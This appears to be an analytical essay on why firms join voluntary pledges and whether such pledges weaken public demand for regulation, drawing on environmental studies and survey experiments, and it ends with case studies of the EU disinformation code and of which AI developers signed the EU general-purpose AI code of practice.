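Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, studied pressure from investors and governments together. They looked at which large American companies publicly answered the Carbon Disclosure Project, a questionnaire about greenhouse gas emissions and climate risks sent on behalf of investors. Companies were more likely to answer if shareholders had filed a climate resolution against them, and also if shareholders had filed one against another firm in their industry.

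Threatened state rules had a similar effect, even on companies outside the industries they targeted. These companies were probably not trying to stop a particular law, since it would not have applied to them. They may have taken the rules as a sign that their own industry would be next, and disclosed either to prepare or to look cooperative. Answering a questionnaire is much cheaper than cutting emissions, so the same pressure might not have produced a more expensive promise.

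Toffel (2019), in *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risk*, found that shareholder activism increased disclosure most when it came from institutional investors, such as pension funds, and particularly from long-term ones. Companies that disclosed their climate risks after such activism later had higher valuations. This may be because investors value openness, as the paper suggests, but companies with little to hide would also be the most willing to disclose.

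### Early joiners, late joiners and poor performers

Firms that join a pledge early may have different reasons from those that join later. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) compares early and late joiners of Climate Challenge, a 1990s programme in which American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit greenhouse gas emissions. The early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association. They also did more to reduce their emissions than the late joiners, many of which cooperated only symbolically.

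The wish to forestall regulation could explain this split between early and later members. The first members had to make the programme credible, because politicians would not have been satisfied if nobody cut emissions. Once it was credible, other utilities could benefit from its reputation without doing much. An average across all members would hide this difference. Potoski and Prakash cite a study by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider which found that utilities in a voluntary climate programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions no more than other utilities did.

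Weak checks can attract poor performers from the start. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested this on the early American version of Responsible Care, which had no outside audits. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, which is the adverse selection that Lenox later described. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

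The trade association made the code compulsory for its members, so a heavily polluting firm might have joined for the lobbying and accepted the code as a condition of membership. The slower improvement is therefore better evidence that the code was weak than that polluters sought it out.

In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, Berliner and Prakash (2015) found a similar pattern in the United Nations Global Compact, whose members endorse principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The Compact relies on members' own reports and does not audit their conduct. Among roughly 3,000 American firms between 2000 and 2010, members did worse than non-members on the aspects of conduct that cost the most to change, and improved only on more superficial ones.

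ISO 14001, with its outside audits, did better than the other two programmes, as club theorists would predict. But three programmes are too few to show that audits were the reason. The programmes also differ in subject, sponsor and period, and the researchers measured pollution for Responsible Care but time out of compliance for ISO 14001.

### What share prices can show

If joining a pledge pays, a company's shares should rise when it announces that it has joined. Economists test this with an event study. They first use past data to work out how the share price normally moves with the market, and then compare the return on the day of the announcement with the return they would have expected. The difference is the abnormal return:

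abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market.

Suppose a company's shares have no drift and normally move 1.2 per cent when the market moves 1 per cent. On the day it joins a pledge, the market rises 0.5 per cent, so its shares should rise 0.6 per cent. They fall 0.3 per cent instead, which makes the abnormal return −0.9 per cent. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $90 million less than expected. Other news that day could explain a single result like this, so researchers average over many companies.

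*Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, 2011) found that companies had significantly negative abnormal stock returns when they announced they were joining Climate Leaders, an EPA programme with targets for cutting greenhouse gases. Joining Ceres, a network with more general environmental commitments, had no significant effect on returns.

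Investors apparently expected the Climate Leaders targets to cost more than they would bring in. This challenges all four explanations for joining, which assume that firms benefit from it. Managers may have known about benefits that investors overlooked, or they may have enjoyed the public praise while shareholders paid for it. The announcement may also have suggested that a company expected costly climate rules, in which case investors may have marked down its shares because of the rules rather than the pledge.

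An event study also measures only the effect of unexpected news. If investors already expected a company to join, its share price will hardly move when it does, however valuable membership is. This may be why Khanna and Damon, who looked at expected profits over a longer period, found a gain from joining 33/50. The programmes also differed in that 33/50 let each firm choose how much to promise.

Barnett and King found that when one American chemical company had an accident, the shares of other chemical companies tended to fall too, which confirms that the industry shared a reputation. These falls became smaller after the industry adopted Responsible Care. King and Lenox found that members did not reduce pollution faster than other companies. Together, these results suggest that a pledge can reassure investors about an industry without making it cleaner.

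However, comparing the years before and after a pledge cannot isolate the pledge's effect. In 1989, at about the time American chemical firms adopted Responsible Care, the government began publishing each factory's toxic releases, which helped investors tell companies apart. If Responsible Care did protect the whole industry, that better explains why the trade association wanted it than why any single firm would choose to join.

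### Why the largest rewards attracted the fewest members

Governments can offer members relief from regulation, which industry groups and NGOs cannot. Yet Coglianese and Nash found that few firms joined three of the EPA's best-known programmes, even though they offered such relief.

| Programme | What joining involved | Main reward | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A short letter | A certificate | About 1,300 |
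| Performance Track | A 29-page application, a compliance check and an assessed management system | Publicity, fewer routine inspections and minor exemptions | 533 |
| Project XL | Negotiations with the EPA, state officials and local groups | Waivers from specific rules | Just over 50 |

Their explanation starts with the risk to the agency. The EPA lends its reputation to any company it singles out as a leader, and it will be embarrassed if that company later has a serious accident or breaks the law. Offering companies more also exposes the agency to more criticism. Environmental groups attacked its plans to give Performance Track members further exemptions, and in 2007 its inspector general found that some members performed below the average for their industry. The EPA protected itself by making the more generous programmes harder to enter.

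For most firms, the added benefits were not worth the effort. The EPA valued its first regulatory concessions to Performance Track members at about $700,000 over three years, or less than $500 a year for each facility. One concession let members store hazardous waste on site for longer, but some managers thought this increased the risk of spills and lawsuits. Project XL offered more, but a proposal cost companies about $350,000 on average, and a final agreement took 26 months. Even so, Intel's agreement spared one of its chip plants 30 to 50 permit reviews a year, with estimated savings in the millions of dollars.

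Coglianese and Nash looked at 29 EPA programmes that were active in 2004 and rated each on how hard it was to enter and how much it offered. Four programmes offered the highest level of benefits, including all three with the toughest entry requirements. Programmes that were harder to enter had fewer members on average. In the most extreme case, Sustainable Futures, only three companies had qualified after nearly three years. It offered faster relief from chemical testing rules in return for training and detailed risk assessments.

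A single programme that taught children about sun safety skews these averages. It had about 13,000 members, which greatly raised the average for easy entry. The comparison also ignores how many organisations could have joined each programme. Two awards for air quality in schools allow a fairer comparison because they had the same potential members. The easier award attracted 54 members and the harder one 44, a small difference in the expected direction.

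ISO 14001, whose requirements resemble Performance Track's, had about ten times as many American members, although it offered no guarantee of regulatory relief. So even when few firms join a government programme, the rest may still want to please regulators and have found a cheaper way to do it.

### Problems with the method

Researchers use statistical models to correct for firms choosing whether to join, but the corrections rest on assumptions that are hard to check. Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, gave researchers a rare chance to observe this kind of choice more directly. It had required a group of hospitals to accept a new payment system, then unexpectedly made the system voluntary for half of them, so researchers knew how each hospital had behaved when it had no choice.

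*Voluntary Regulation*, a study of this change, found that once participation became voluntary, hospitals were more likely to take part if they could increase their revenue without changing anything they did, or if they had changed their behaviour a great deal when participation was compulsory. Both kinds of hospital would look the same on a list of members, although only the second changed its behaviour in return for the government's money. Researchers studying pledges can seldom tell the two kinds of member apart using data from before firms joined.

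The traits that researchers measure also indicate motives only roughly. A large firm is more visible, has more to lose in a lawsuit and has more influence over whether a law passes. The finding that large firms join is therefore consistent with almost any explanation. Innes and Sam list size as a sign of both forestalling and fear of liability. Sierra Club membership has the same weakness, as the earlier test on toxic releases showed. Inspections are a better measure because they are actions officials took toward a particular firm, but they reflect the enforcement of existing law more than the threat of a new one.

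Nearly all the data come from American environmental programmes, many of them from the 1990s. Factories had to report their toxic releases every year whether or not they joined a programme, so researchers could compare members and non-members on the same measure. The studies concentrate on joining, and none set out to explain which firms later left.

AI pledges are hard to study statistically because very few companies develop frontier models. Suppose ten developers are invited to sign a pledge, and five of them are under government investigation. Four of those five sign, as do two of the other five, so signing is twice as common among the firms under investigation. But even if investigations had no effect on signing, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 26 per cent of the time.

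Potoski and Prakash could detect the modest effect of inspections on joining because they had thousands of facilities to compare. Wang and colleagues have scored how well AI companies kept their 2023 commitments to the White House, but only 16 companies made them. With so few firms, a regression could not separate the effects of size, public reputation and exposure to regulation, especially since the largest developers also tend to have the most of the other two.

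## Experiments on whether pledges weaken demand for regulation

A pledge can hold off a law only if it changes what voters, campaigners or officials want. Several research teams have run survey experiments, mostly about environmental pledges, to test whether this happens.

### A weak pledge that everyone signs

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation. They reached the activists with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation group, and the officials through a survey that served as the pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel.

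Malhotra (2019) later explained the procedure for general readers, using the example of plastic packaging. Respondents first said how strongly they supported a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about ways companies might regulate themselves. In a shallow version, companies would make their containers from 30 per cent recycled material, and in a deep version from 70 per cent. Either half or all of the companies would take part. Respondents then said again how strongly they supported the ban.

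Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Malhotra and his co-authors also used simulations to estimate how often supporters of regulation would prevail. With no self-regulation, they prevailed in 68 per cent of cases. A deep pledge by the whole industry cut this to 4 per cent, and a shallow one cut it to 16 per cent, about four-fifths as large a reduction. When only part of the industry took part, even a deep pledge made little difference.

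These percentages describe simulated political contests, so they exaggerate how much individuals changed their minds. If 53 of 100 voters support a ban and a pledge leads five of them to change their minds, support falls to 48 and the ban loses its majority. The same shift would not change the result of a lopsided contest.

The importance of coverage is surprising if people care only about results. Suppose all packaging companies are the same size and those outside the pledge use no recycled material. A deep pledge by half of them would bring recycled content to 35 per cent across the industry, while a shallow pledge by all of them would bring it to 30 per cent. The shallow pledge does less for the environment but far more to reduce demand for a law. In the forestalling model, by contrast, citizens respond to total abatement, regardless of which firms provide it. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide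 greenwashing may be effective", and suggests that people may see a pledge as a true substitute for regulation only when it covers everyone, as a law would.

### What a holdout does to a pledge

If this is right, a company that refuses to sign can weaken a pledge's effect more than its size suggests. How much more is uncertain, because many real pledges cover somewhere between half of an industry and all of it, which is a wide range. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported an effect "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the published article, they more cautiously described the effect as strongest when all companies joined. A pledge that covers 80 per cent of an industry might be nearly useless according to the first version and fairly useful according to the second.

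The fame of the companies involved may also matter. Respondents in the packaging example learned what share of companies would take part, whereas newspaper readers learn which company refused. If nine small firms sign a pledge and the market leader does not, the pledge covers 90 per cent of the firms but may cover less than half of sales. The public would probably hear more about the leader's refusal than about the nine signatures.

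If the public is reassured only when every firm joins, firms also can't free ride. In the earlier example of ten equal firms, four could prevent the law by sharing 3.7 units of abatement. If all ten have to join, each abates only 0.37 units, and any firm that leaves brings on the law and has to abate 1 unit instead. Every firm that wants to avoid the law therefore has a good reason to sign.

But each firm can now also wreck the pledge. A company that would gain from the law, or doubts it will pass, has little reason to protect the others. A company that is worried about the law, but less so than its rivals, can demand weaker standards in return for signing. The sponsor can safely agree if the public pays more attention to the number of members than to what they have promised. An industry trying to hold off a law would therefore be expected to produce a broad but shallow pledge, but so could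 a sponsor that wanted as many signatures as possible for other reasons.

### When corporate action raises support for a law

Companies that change their own practices can also make a law more popular. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies on changes to politically contested practices, like switching to cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry. They tested whether people might want a law less because companies seemed to be dealing with the problem, or more because the companies' action drew attention to the need for regulation. Consistent with the second idea, announced changes could increase support for legislation, but the effect depended on the respondent's political orientation.

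Unlike the law in the packaging example, the legislation Dana and Nadler asked about would require every company to do what some had already announced. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes a project on the same question, gives the example of McDonald's. If the company stops selling eggs from caged hens, its customers might become more willing to ban the cages. They might reason that the ban must be practical if McDonald's can manage without them. Customers who distrust animal welfare campaigners might also find a burger chain more persuasive. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when they explain a proposal to the public.

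A voluntary pledge can increase support for regulation in one way and reduce it in another. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an experiment about Walmart's voluntary efforts on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, three areas in which investors assess companies.) Participants who read about these efforts thought Walmart was less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support for regulation. They also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support.

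The overall difference in support was about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared separate groups, and about 5 points when they compared the same people's answers. They judged this difference too small to matter in practice. They also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' experiment on an industry-wide pledge and reported a null result. This weakens the case that broad pledges reliably reduce demand for a law, though one null result does not show that they never do.

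Small effects are easy to miss. The 3-point difference was about one-seventh of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely people's answers vary. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d*, measured in standard deviations, an experiment needs roughly

*n* = 15.7/*d*²

people in each of two groups. For one-seventh of a standard deviation, that is about 770 people per group. An experiment with 200 people per group would usually find nothing even if the effect were real, and it would be more likely to produce a statistically significant result if chance had exaggerated the effect.

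### Swiss voters and credible promises

Switzerland is useful for studying these questions because its citizens vote directly on many laws. In 2020, they voted on the Responsible Business Initiative, a proposal about the conduct of Swiss companies abroad. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer used the referendum for a survey experiment with 1,564 people, reported in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021). About 60 per cent initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation reduced this support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

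This may be consistent with the finding that a shallow pledge works almost as well as a deep one, because a shallow pledge can still be credible. A company that says it will use 30 per cent recycled plastic and publishes audited figures is promising little, but people have good reason to believe it. The packaging scenario may also have left less room for doubt, because it asked people to imagine that companies regulated themselves in a particular way. Outside an experiment, people have to decide whether companies will do it at all.

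*Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports an experiment on which kinds of voluntary scheme citizens prefer. In it, 1,941 Swiss citizens each compared five pairs of policies that combined company action with state oversight and whose features varied at random. The policies concerned either pesticides or the financial sector's contribution to climate change. On both subjects, people preferred schemes with monitoring, public information and a trigger for new legislation if voluntary action failed. Many citizens therefore do not see a pledge as a replacement for law.

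They also preferred schemes that groups outside government had helped to design. NRP 73 (2021), the Swiss research programme that included this work, reports that citizens would accept a less stringent government mandate if the process was inclusive. An industry might therefore win milder terms by inviting campaigners to help write its pledge. In a separate experiment, respondents held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's results when outside groups had taken part. That gives politicians a reason to favour a jointly written pledge, since they may be blamed less if it fails.

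A single company can also benefit politically from its own promises. Kolcava, Scholderer and Bernauer surveyed 6,726 people in Germany and the United States. According to NRP 73's *Engaging in voluntary environmental action can be rewarding for firms*, people were more willing to support a favourable political environment for a company if it had a good environmental record and made ambitious commitments. Ambition matters here, probably because people were judging one firm rather than whether an industry needed a law. Other companies cannot share this reward without earning it, so a firm has a reason to do more than its rivals even when an industry-wide pledge would reward it for doing the minimum.

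### What happens when critics attack the pledge

Campaigners usually challenge weak pledges. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava 2022) tested how accusing companies of exaggeration affects that demand, in an experiment with 2,112 Swiss citizens in late 2019. One group read about either retailers that had promised to reduce plastic packaging or car importers that had promised to sell more climate-friendly cars. A second group read the same promises followed by a magazine-style article that accused the companies of greenwashing. A third read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure.

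People who read the accusation rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than those who read the neutral text. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.48 points, that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest. But they were not significantly more supportive of a law to cut the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars, or of a law requiring companies to report on their efforts. Their support for mandatory reporting was 0.16 points higher than that of people who had read only the promises, but this difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

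With about 700 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.15 standard deviations or more. It might have missed an effect as small as the one in the Walmart study, but it probably would have detected a large public backlash. A company accused of making a weak pledge could therefore lose the public's trust without facing much more demand for a law. That is a serious loss for a firm that joined for its reputation, but it may hardly matter to one that joined only to hold off regulation.

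The averages combine political groups that responded differently. People on the left, and people who cared strongly about the environment, became less supportive of regulation after reading about the companies' promises. The accusation did not raise their support above that of similar people who had read the neutral text. On the right, the promises raised support for regulation slightly but not significantly, while some of the increases after the accusation were significant. Kolcava suggests that people on the right may see a law as a minimum standard that follows from what companies already do. This could also help to explain Dana and Nadler's results. But Kolcava divided the respondents in several ways, which makes it more likely that some of the differences arose by chance.

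The accusation had more effect on opinions about cars in one respect, raising support for mandatory reports from car importers by 0.24 points compared with the neutral text, again significant only at the 10 per cent level. It also made people think regulation would cost car buyers less, perhaps because companies that have done little can still make cheap improvements. For packaging, it made people feel that consumers had more responsibility for the problem, and people who decide to buy fewer packaged sandwiches may feel less need for a law on packaging.

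### Why the results differ

The experiments that found a large drop in demand tested different situations from those that found little or none, and one difference was how much of the industry had acted. Malhotra and colleagues described action by a whole industry, while the Walmart study described action by one company. A law adds much more when only one company has acted than when every company already has.

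A pledge's effect on support for a law also depends on how strict the law is compared with the pledge. A promise to use 30 per cent recycled plastic falls far short of a ban on plastic packaging, so someone who hears the promise may decide that a ban goes too far. A law that requires what the companies already do looks moderate, and the companies can hardly call it impossible. A single pledge could therefore reduce support for a strict bill and increase support for a mild one. That would suit both companies trying to avoid a strict law and companies hoping to turn their existing practice into law.

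These two explanations are hard to separate because the clearest drop in demand came from a study that combined full coverage with a strict law. A better experiment would vary both. If a pledge by every company still reduced support for a law that copied it, coverage would matter more. If support rose, the gap between the pledge and the law would matter more.

People's existing opinions also limit what a pledge can do. Before Kolcava's experiment, about 44 per cent of respondents named plastic waste or car emissions as the most important environmental issue in Swiss politics, and 88 per cent ranked at least one of them in their top three. Support for regulating disposable products was already high, which left little room for an accusation to raise it. On an unfamiliar issue, a pledge might have more influence because it could be the first thing people hear. It might also alert them to a problem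 they had never considered, as Dana and Nadler proposed.

Legislators may respond to the campaign behind a pledge as well as to the pledge itself. Activists often pressure companies directly, for example through boycotts, and political scientists call this "private politics". *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness* (Druckman and Valdes, 2019) uses a survey experiment to study how it affects state legislators. This is a separate question from whether a pledge satisfies people who want regulation. A legislator might leave an issue alone because companies have solved it, or because the people who care about it are talking to companies rather than legislators.

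### From the questionnaire to politics

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' pledges weaken demand for AI regulation. Polls on whether people trust AI companies to regulate themselves measure how much regulation people want, but not whether a pledge changes that. If 70 per cent of people want a law after companies sign a pledge, the figure might have been 60 or 80 per cent without it.

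The environmental results may not carry over to AI pledges. Shoppers can avoid plastic packaging and see whether a supermarket has changed it, but they have no similar way to check how an AI company tests its models. They may therefore rely more on who has signed, or they may trust no pledge without outside audits. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a single refusal also noticeably reduces a pledge's coverage. The White House accord of September 2026 would make a good test. Researchers could vary how many companies respondents believe have signed, then ask whether they support a bill that copies the accord and another that goes further.

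Even a well-designed experiment exaggerates how much attention people pay to pledges. Kolcava hid the button for the next page for 15 seconds so that respondents would read about the companies' promises, and asked those who failed a comprehension question to read the text again. Most voters never study a corporate pledge that carefully. If hearing about a pledge lowered support for a law by 5 points but only one voter in ten heard about it, average support would fall by half a point. Activists and officials are more likely to follow such news, and they decide whether a campaign or a bill goes ahead, so their answers in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments may matter more than voters' answers.

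Opinions measured minutes after someone reads a text may also fade, or change when opponents reply. Kolcava's accusation is a small version of a counter-campaign, but a real one lasts for months and involves politicians, companies and the press. In the Swiss referendum, the Responsible Business Initiative won 50.7 per cent of the vote, compared with the roughly 60 per cent who had supported state intervention in the survey. The two questions were not identical, so the campaign may not explain the whole difference. The proposal failed anyway because it won a majority in only 8 of the 26 cantons, according to *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative* (2020) by economiesuisse, a Swiss business federation. A milder alternative from the government and parliament took effect instead.

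Malhotra argues that Juul, a maker of nicotine vaping devices, restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours to prevent tougher measures, such as a ban on all flavours. The experiments make this strategy plausible, but they cannot show that Juul's executives intended it, because they measure how pledges affect opinion, not why companies make them. Executives might also pledge in order to prevent a law but misjudge how the public will react.

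## Case evidence: two EU codes with a law behind them

The European Union's codes on disinformation and general-purpose AI were voluntary, but a company that refused to sign one still had to obey a law on the same subject. A company therefore avoids less by refusing these codes than by refusing an ordinary pledge. Signing can also make it easier to deal with the authority that enforces the law, a benefit few pledge sponsors can offer.

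### The disinformation code and Twitter's exit

In April 2018, the European Commission, the EU's executive, called for a code on online disinformation and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were poor. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed one that autumn. They promised to cut off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation, disclose who paid for political advertising, act against fake accounts and support researchers.

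Companies signed the code under an explicit threat of legislation, so it looks like an attempt to forestall a law. If so, the attempt failed within about two years. In September 2020 the Commission concluded that companies had applied the code unevenly and that outsiders lacked the data to check them. That December it proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

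A much more detailed code followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments, 128 specific measures and 34 signatories. Legislators had agreed on the DSA two months earlier, so the signatories cannot have hoped to prevent it, but they could hope to make compliance easier. Under the Act's preamble, following a code may count as a way of reducing risk, and refusing to take part without a proper explanation may count against a platform. Signing does not, however, prove compliance.

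Twitter left the new code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. The Commission had criticised Twitter's first report under the code for missing data, and the DSA was due to bind the largest platforms from late August. Twitter gave little public explanation for leaving.

It is hard to find any harm to X, formerly Twitter, that came specifically from leaving the code. In December 2023, the Commission opened its first formal DSA investigation, into X, and disinformation was one of the subjects. Two years later it fined the company €120 million, but for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission also investigated Meta and TikTok, which had stayed in the code. X may have attracted attention sooner because it left, but Musk had also cut moderation staff and started selling the verification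 badges, which could have led to an investigation anyway.

Other platforms stayed but promised less. On 1 July 2025, the code became an official code of conduct under the DSA, which it had not been when Twitter left. Independent auditors now check whether the largest platforms keep their commitments. In January 2025, with the change approaching, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube. Other large signatories also dropped commitments before the conversion, and X remained outside.

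The theory of preparation for law predicts that firms will promise less when they expect a promise to gain legal force. But American politics changed at the same time. That same month, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, where no EU code applied, so the code's new legal status was probably only part of the reason firms promised less.

### What a signature on the AI code buys

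A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Under the EU's AI Act, developers that offer one in Europe must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used to train it. Developers of the most advanced models must also manage "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them, could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026.

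Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. The Safety and Security chapter covers how to manage systemic risks, so it matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

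The European Commission (2025) has explained how it will treat companies that sign and companies that don't:

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code |
| Supervision | The AI Office mainly monitors whether the firm keeps to the code | The firm may face more requests for information and for access to test its models |
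| Changing course | May leave at any time, and decides whether to sign each update | May sign at any time |

A firm that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits for that chapter only. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

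A company can decline each new version, so it also has less reason to fear that the sponsor will tighten the rules after it joins.

A firm has to weigh these benefits against anything the code demands beyond the Act. Suppose a developer would have to spend €3 million on legal work and extra inspections to prove in its own way that it complies with one part of the Act. If the matching chapter requires €1 million of work that the Act does not, signing saves €2 million. If the chapter requires €5 million of extra work, refusing saves €2 million. Firms can sign chapters separately, so they can make this calculation for each of the three chapters.

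### The companies that signed everything

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported 26 names on the first list. Some firms have therefore gone, but all the large companies that Kroet named as full signatories remain.

Anthropic said that the code advanced principles it had long supported, and OpenAI linked its signature to offering its models across Europe. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced that the company would sign but warned that the Act and the code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". A company that signs a text it has just criticised probably does so to make compliance easier. Mistral had likewise joined a business petition to delay the Act before signing all three chapters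 of the code.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the Copyright chapter even though newspapers and authors had sued them over training data before the code came out. The chapter does not protect signatories from such suits, but a company that expects difficult questions about its data may value an answer that regulators have approved in advance, even if that answer doesn't bind a court.

Most of these companies also sell AI to European businesses, whose lawyers want to know that a supplier complies with the Act. Microsoft and Amazon sell other developers' models too, through their cloud services. The leading American developers already had their own safety policies, so the Safety and Security chapter probably required less new work from them than from a newcomer. Companies with much to gain and fairly little new work to do would be expected to sign, but so would companies that wanted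 to look responsible.

### Why xAI signed one chapter

xAI, Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

xAI chose the chapter with the most demanding written requirements of the three. A firm that wanted credit for signing with little effort would have chosen the Transparency chapter, which mostly involves filling in a form. But xAI was building frontier models and had already drafted a risk policy, so it would have to do much of the safety work under the Act whatever it signed.

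Given what xAI said, copyright is a reasonable guess at why it didn't sign the rest of the code. It cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Google also train on huge amounts of material from the web and signed the copyright chapter. xAI may have had less to gain from signing. It had fewer European business customers than Microsoft or Google, and X, which it had bought in March 2025, was already in a long dispute with the Commission, so a little goodwill in Brussels may have seemed less valuable. Musk has also warned about AI risk for years while attacking European regulation of speech, and the partial signature fits those opinions as well as it fits a business calculation.

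xAI opted out of the transparency and copyright chapters, but it is still bound by the legal duties they cover and has to show compliance by other means.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the EU's AI code. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes a statement by Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

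Meta's complaint about uncertainty is weaker than its complaint about scope. By refusing to sign, Meta avoids any doubt about what the code's measures mean, but it must then persuade the AI Office that its alternative is good enough. The complaint about scope makes more economic sense. If the code requires more than the Act, a company that doesn't sign can do only the legal minimum and put the savings toward legal costs. How much it saves depends on how the AI Office uses the code. If the company must compare its measures with the code line by line, it may have to match most of what the code requires.

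Kaplan also cited the petition for a delay, which about 40 large businesses had signed (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). Companies had a reason to wait if the Act might be postponed. But Mistral signed the code despite backing the petition, and the Commission did not postpone these duties.

Another possible reason is that Meta published its models. In 2025 its main models had open weights, so anyone could download and run them. A developer can't easily monitor or withdraw a model running on other people's computers, which makes some safety measures harder to carry out. Giving models away also left Meta with fewer paying business customers to reassure. The Act exempts open models from some documentation, which makes the Transparency chapter less useful to their developers. But this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) points out in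 *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mistral also publishes open models, but it signed everything.

It will soon be possible to test this explanation better, because Meta has changed its business. In October 2026 it released its most capable model, Muse Wonder, which developers can reach through a Meta service, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, but it wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). If openness was the main obstacle, Meta should now find the code easier to follow and more useful. If it still refuses to sign, that would suggest it objected to something else, perhaps the copyright rules. Meta complained in 2024 that inconsistent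 decisions by European regulators left it unsure what data it could train on.

Meta's other disputes with the EU don't distinguish it from the companies that signed. The Commission fined Meta €200 million under competition rules for digital platforms three months before Meta refused to sign the code. But Google has had at least as many disputes with the Commission, including an €890 million fine under the same rules in July 2026, and has remained a signatory.

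A year later, in July 2026, Meta signed a separate code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Markus Reinisch, its head of public policy in Europe, wrote in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) that the company had been working on such labels since February 2024. He also warned against confusing people with too many labels and adding to the regulatory burden.

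Both codes offer the same kind of legal benefit, so Meta cannot have been objecting to voluntary codes in general. Following the labelling code also takes work. Signatories have to put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images and video, and offer a free tool for detecting them (PPC Land, 2026). But these requirements were closer to what Meta was already doing than the other code's were.

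The content of the two codes seems to explain Meta's choices better than the approach of enforcement does. The AI Office's power to fine developers under the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, the same day that the labelling duties took effect, so fear of fines would have been a reason to sign both codes. A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $6.8 billion for Meta, based on its revenue of $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Yet Meta had still not signed the earlier code at the end of July, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

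### The missing Chinese developers

No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list, although the Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others have not given a public reason comparable to Kaplan's.

In August 2026, a research group in Dublin could find the compulsory summary of training data from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The code offers a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, which is of little use to a firm that does not expect anyone to make it comply. Many Chinese models also have open weights, so European businesses can run them without buying anything from the developer, and the EU has less commercial pressure to apply. These companies' decision not to sign probably has more to do with how they rate the EU's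 power to enforce the Act than with any chapter of the code.

### Did signatories get the easier treatment?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected developers either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, refusing to sign frees a company from less than Kaplan's argument implies, because the Office also measures companies that rejected the code against it.

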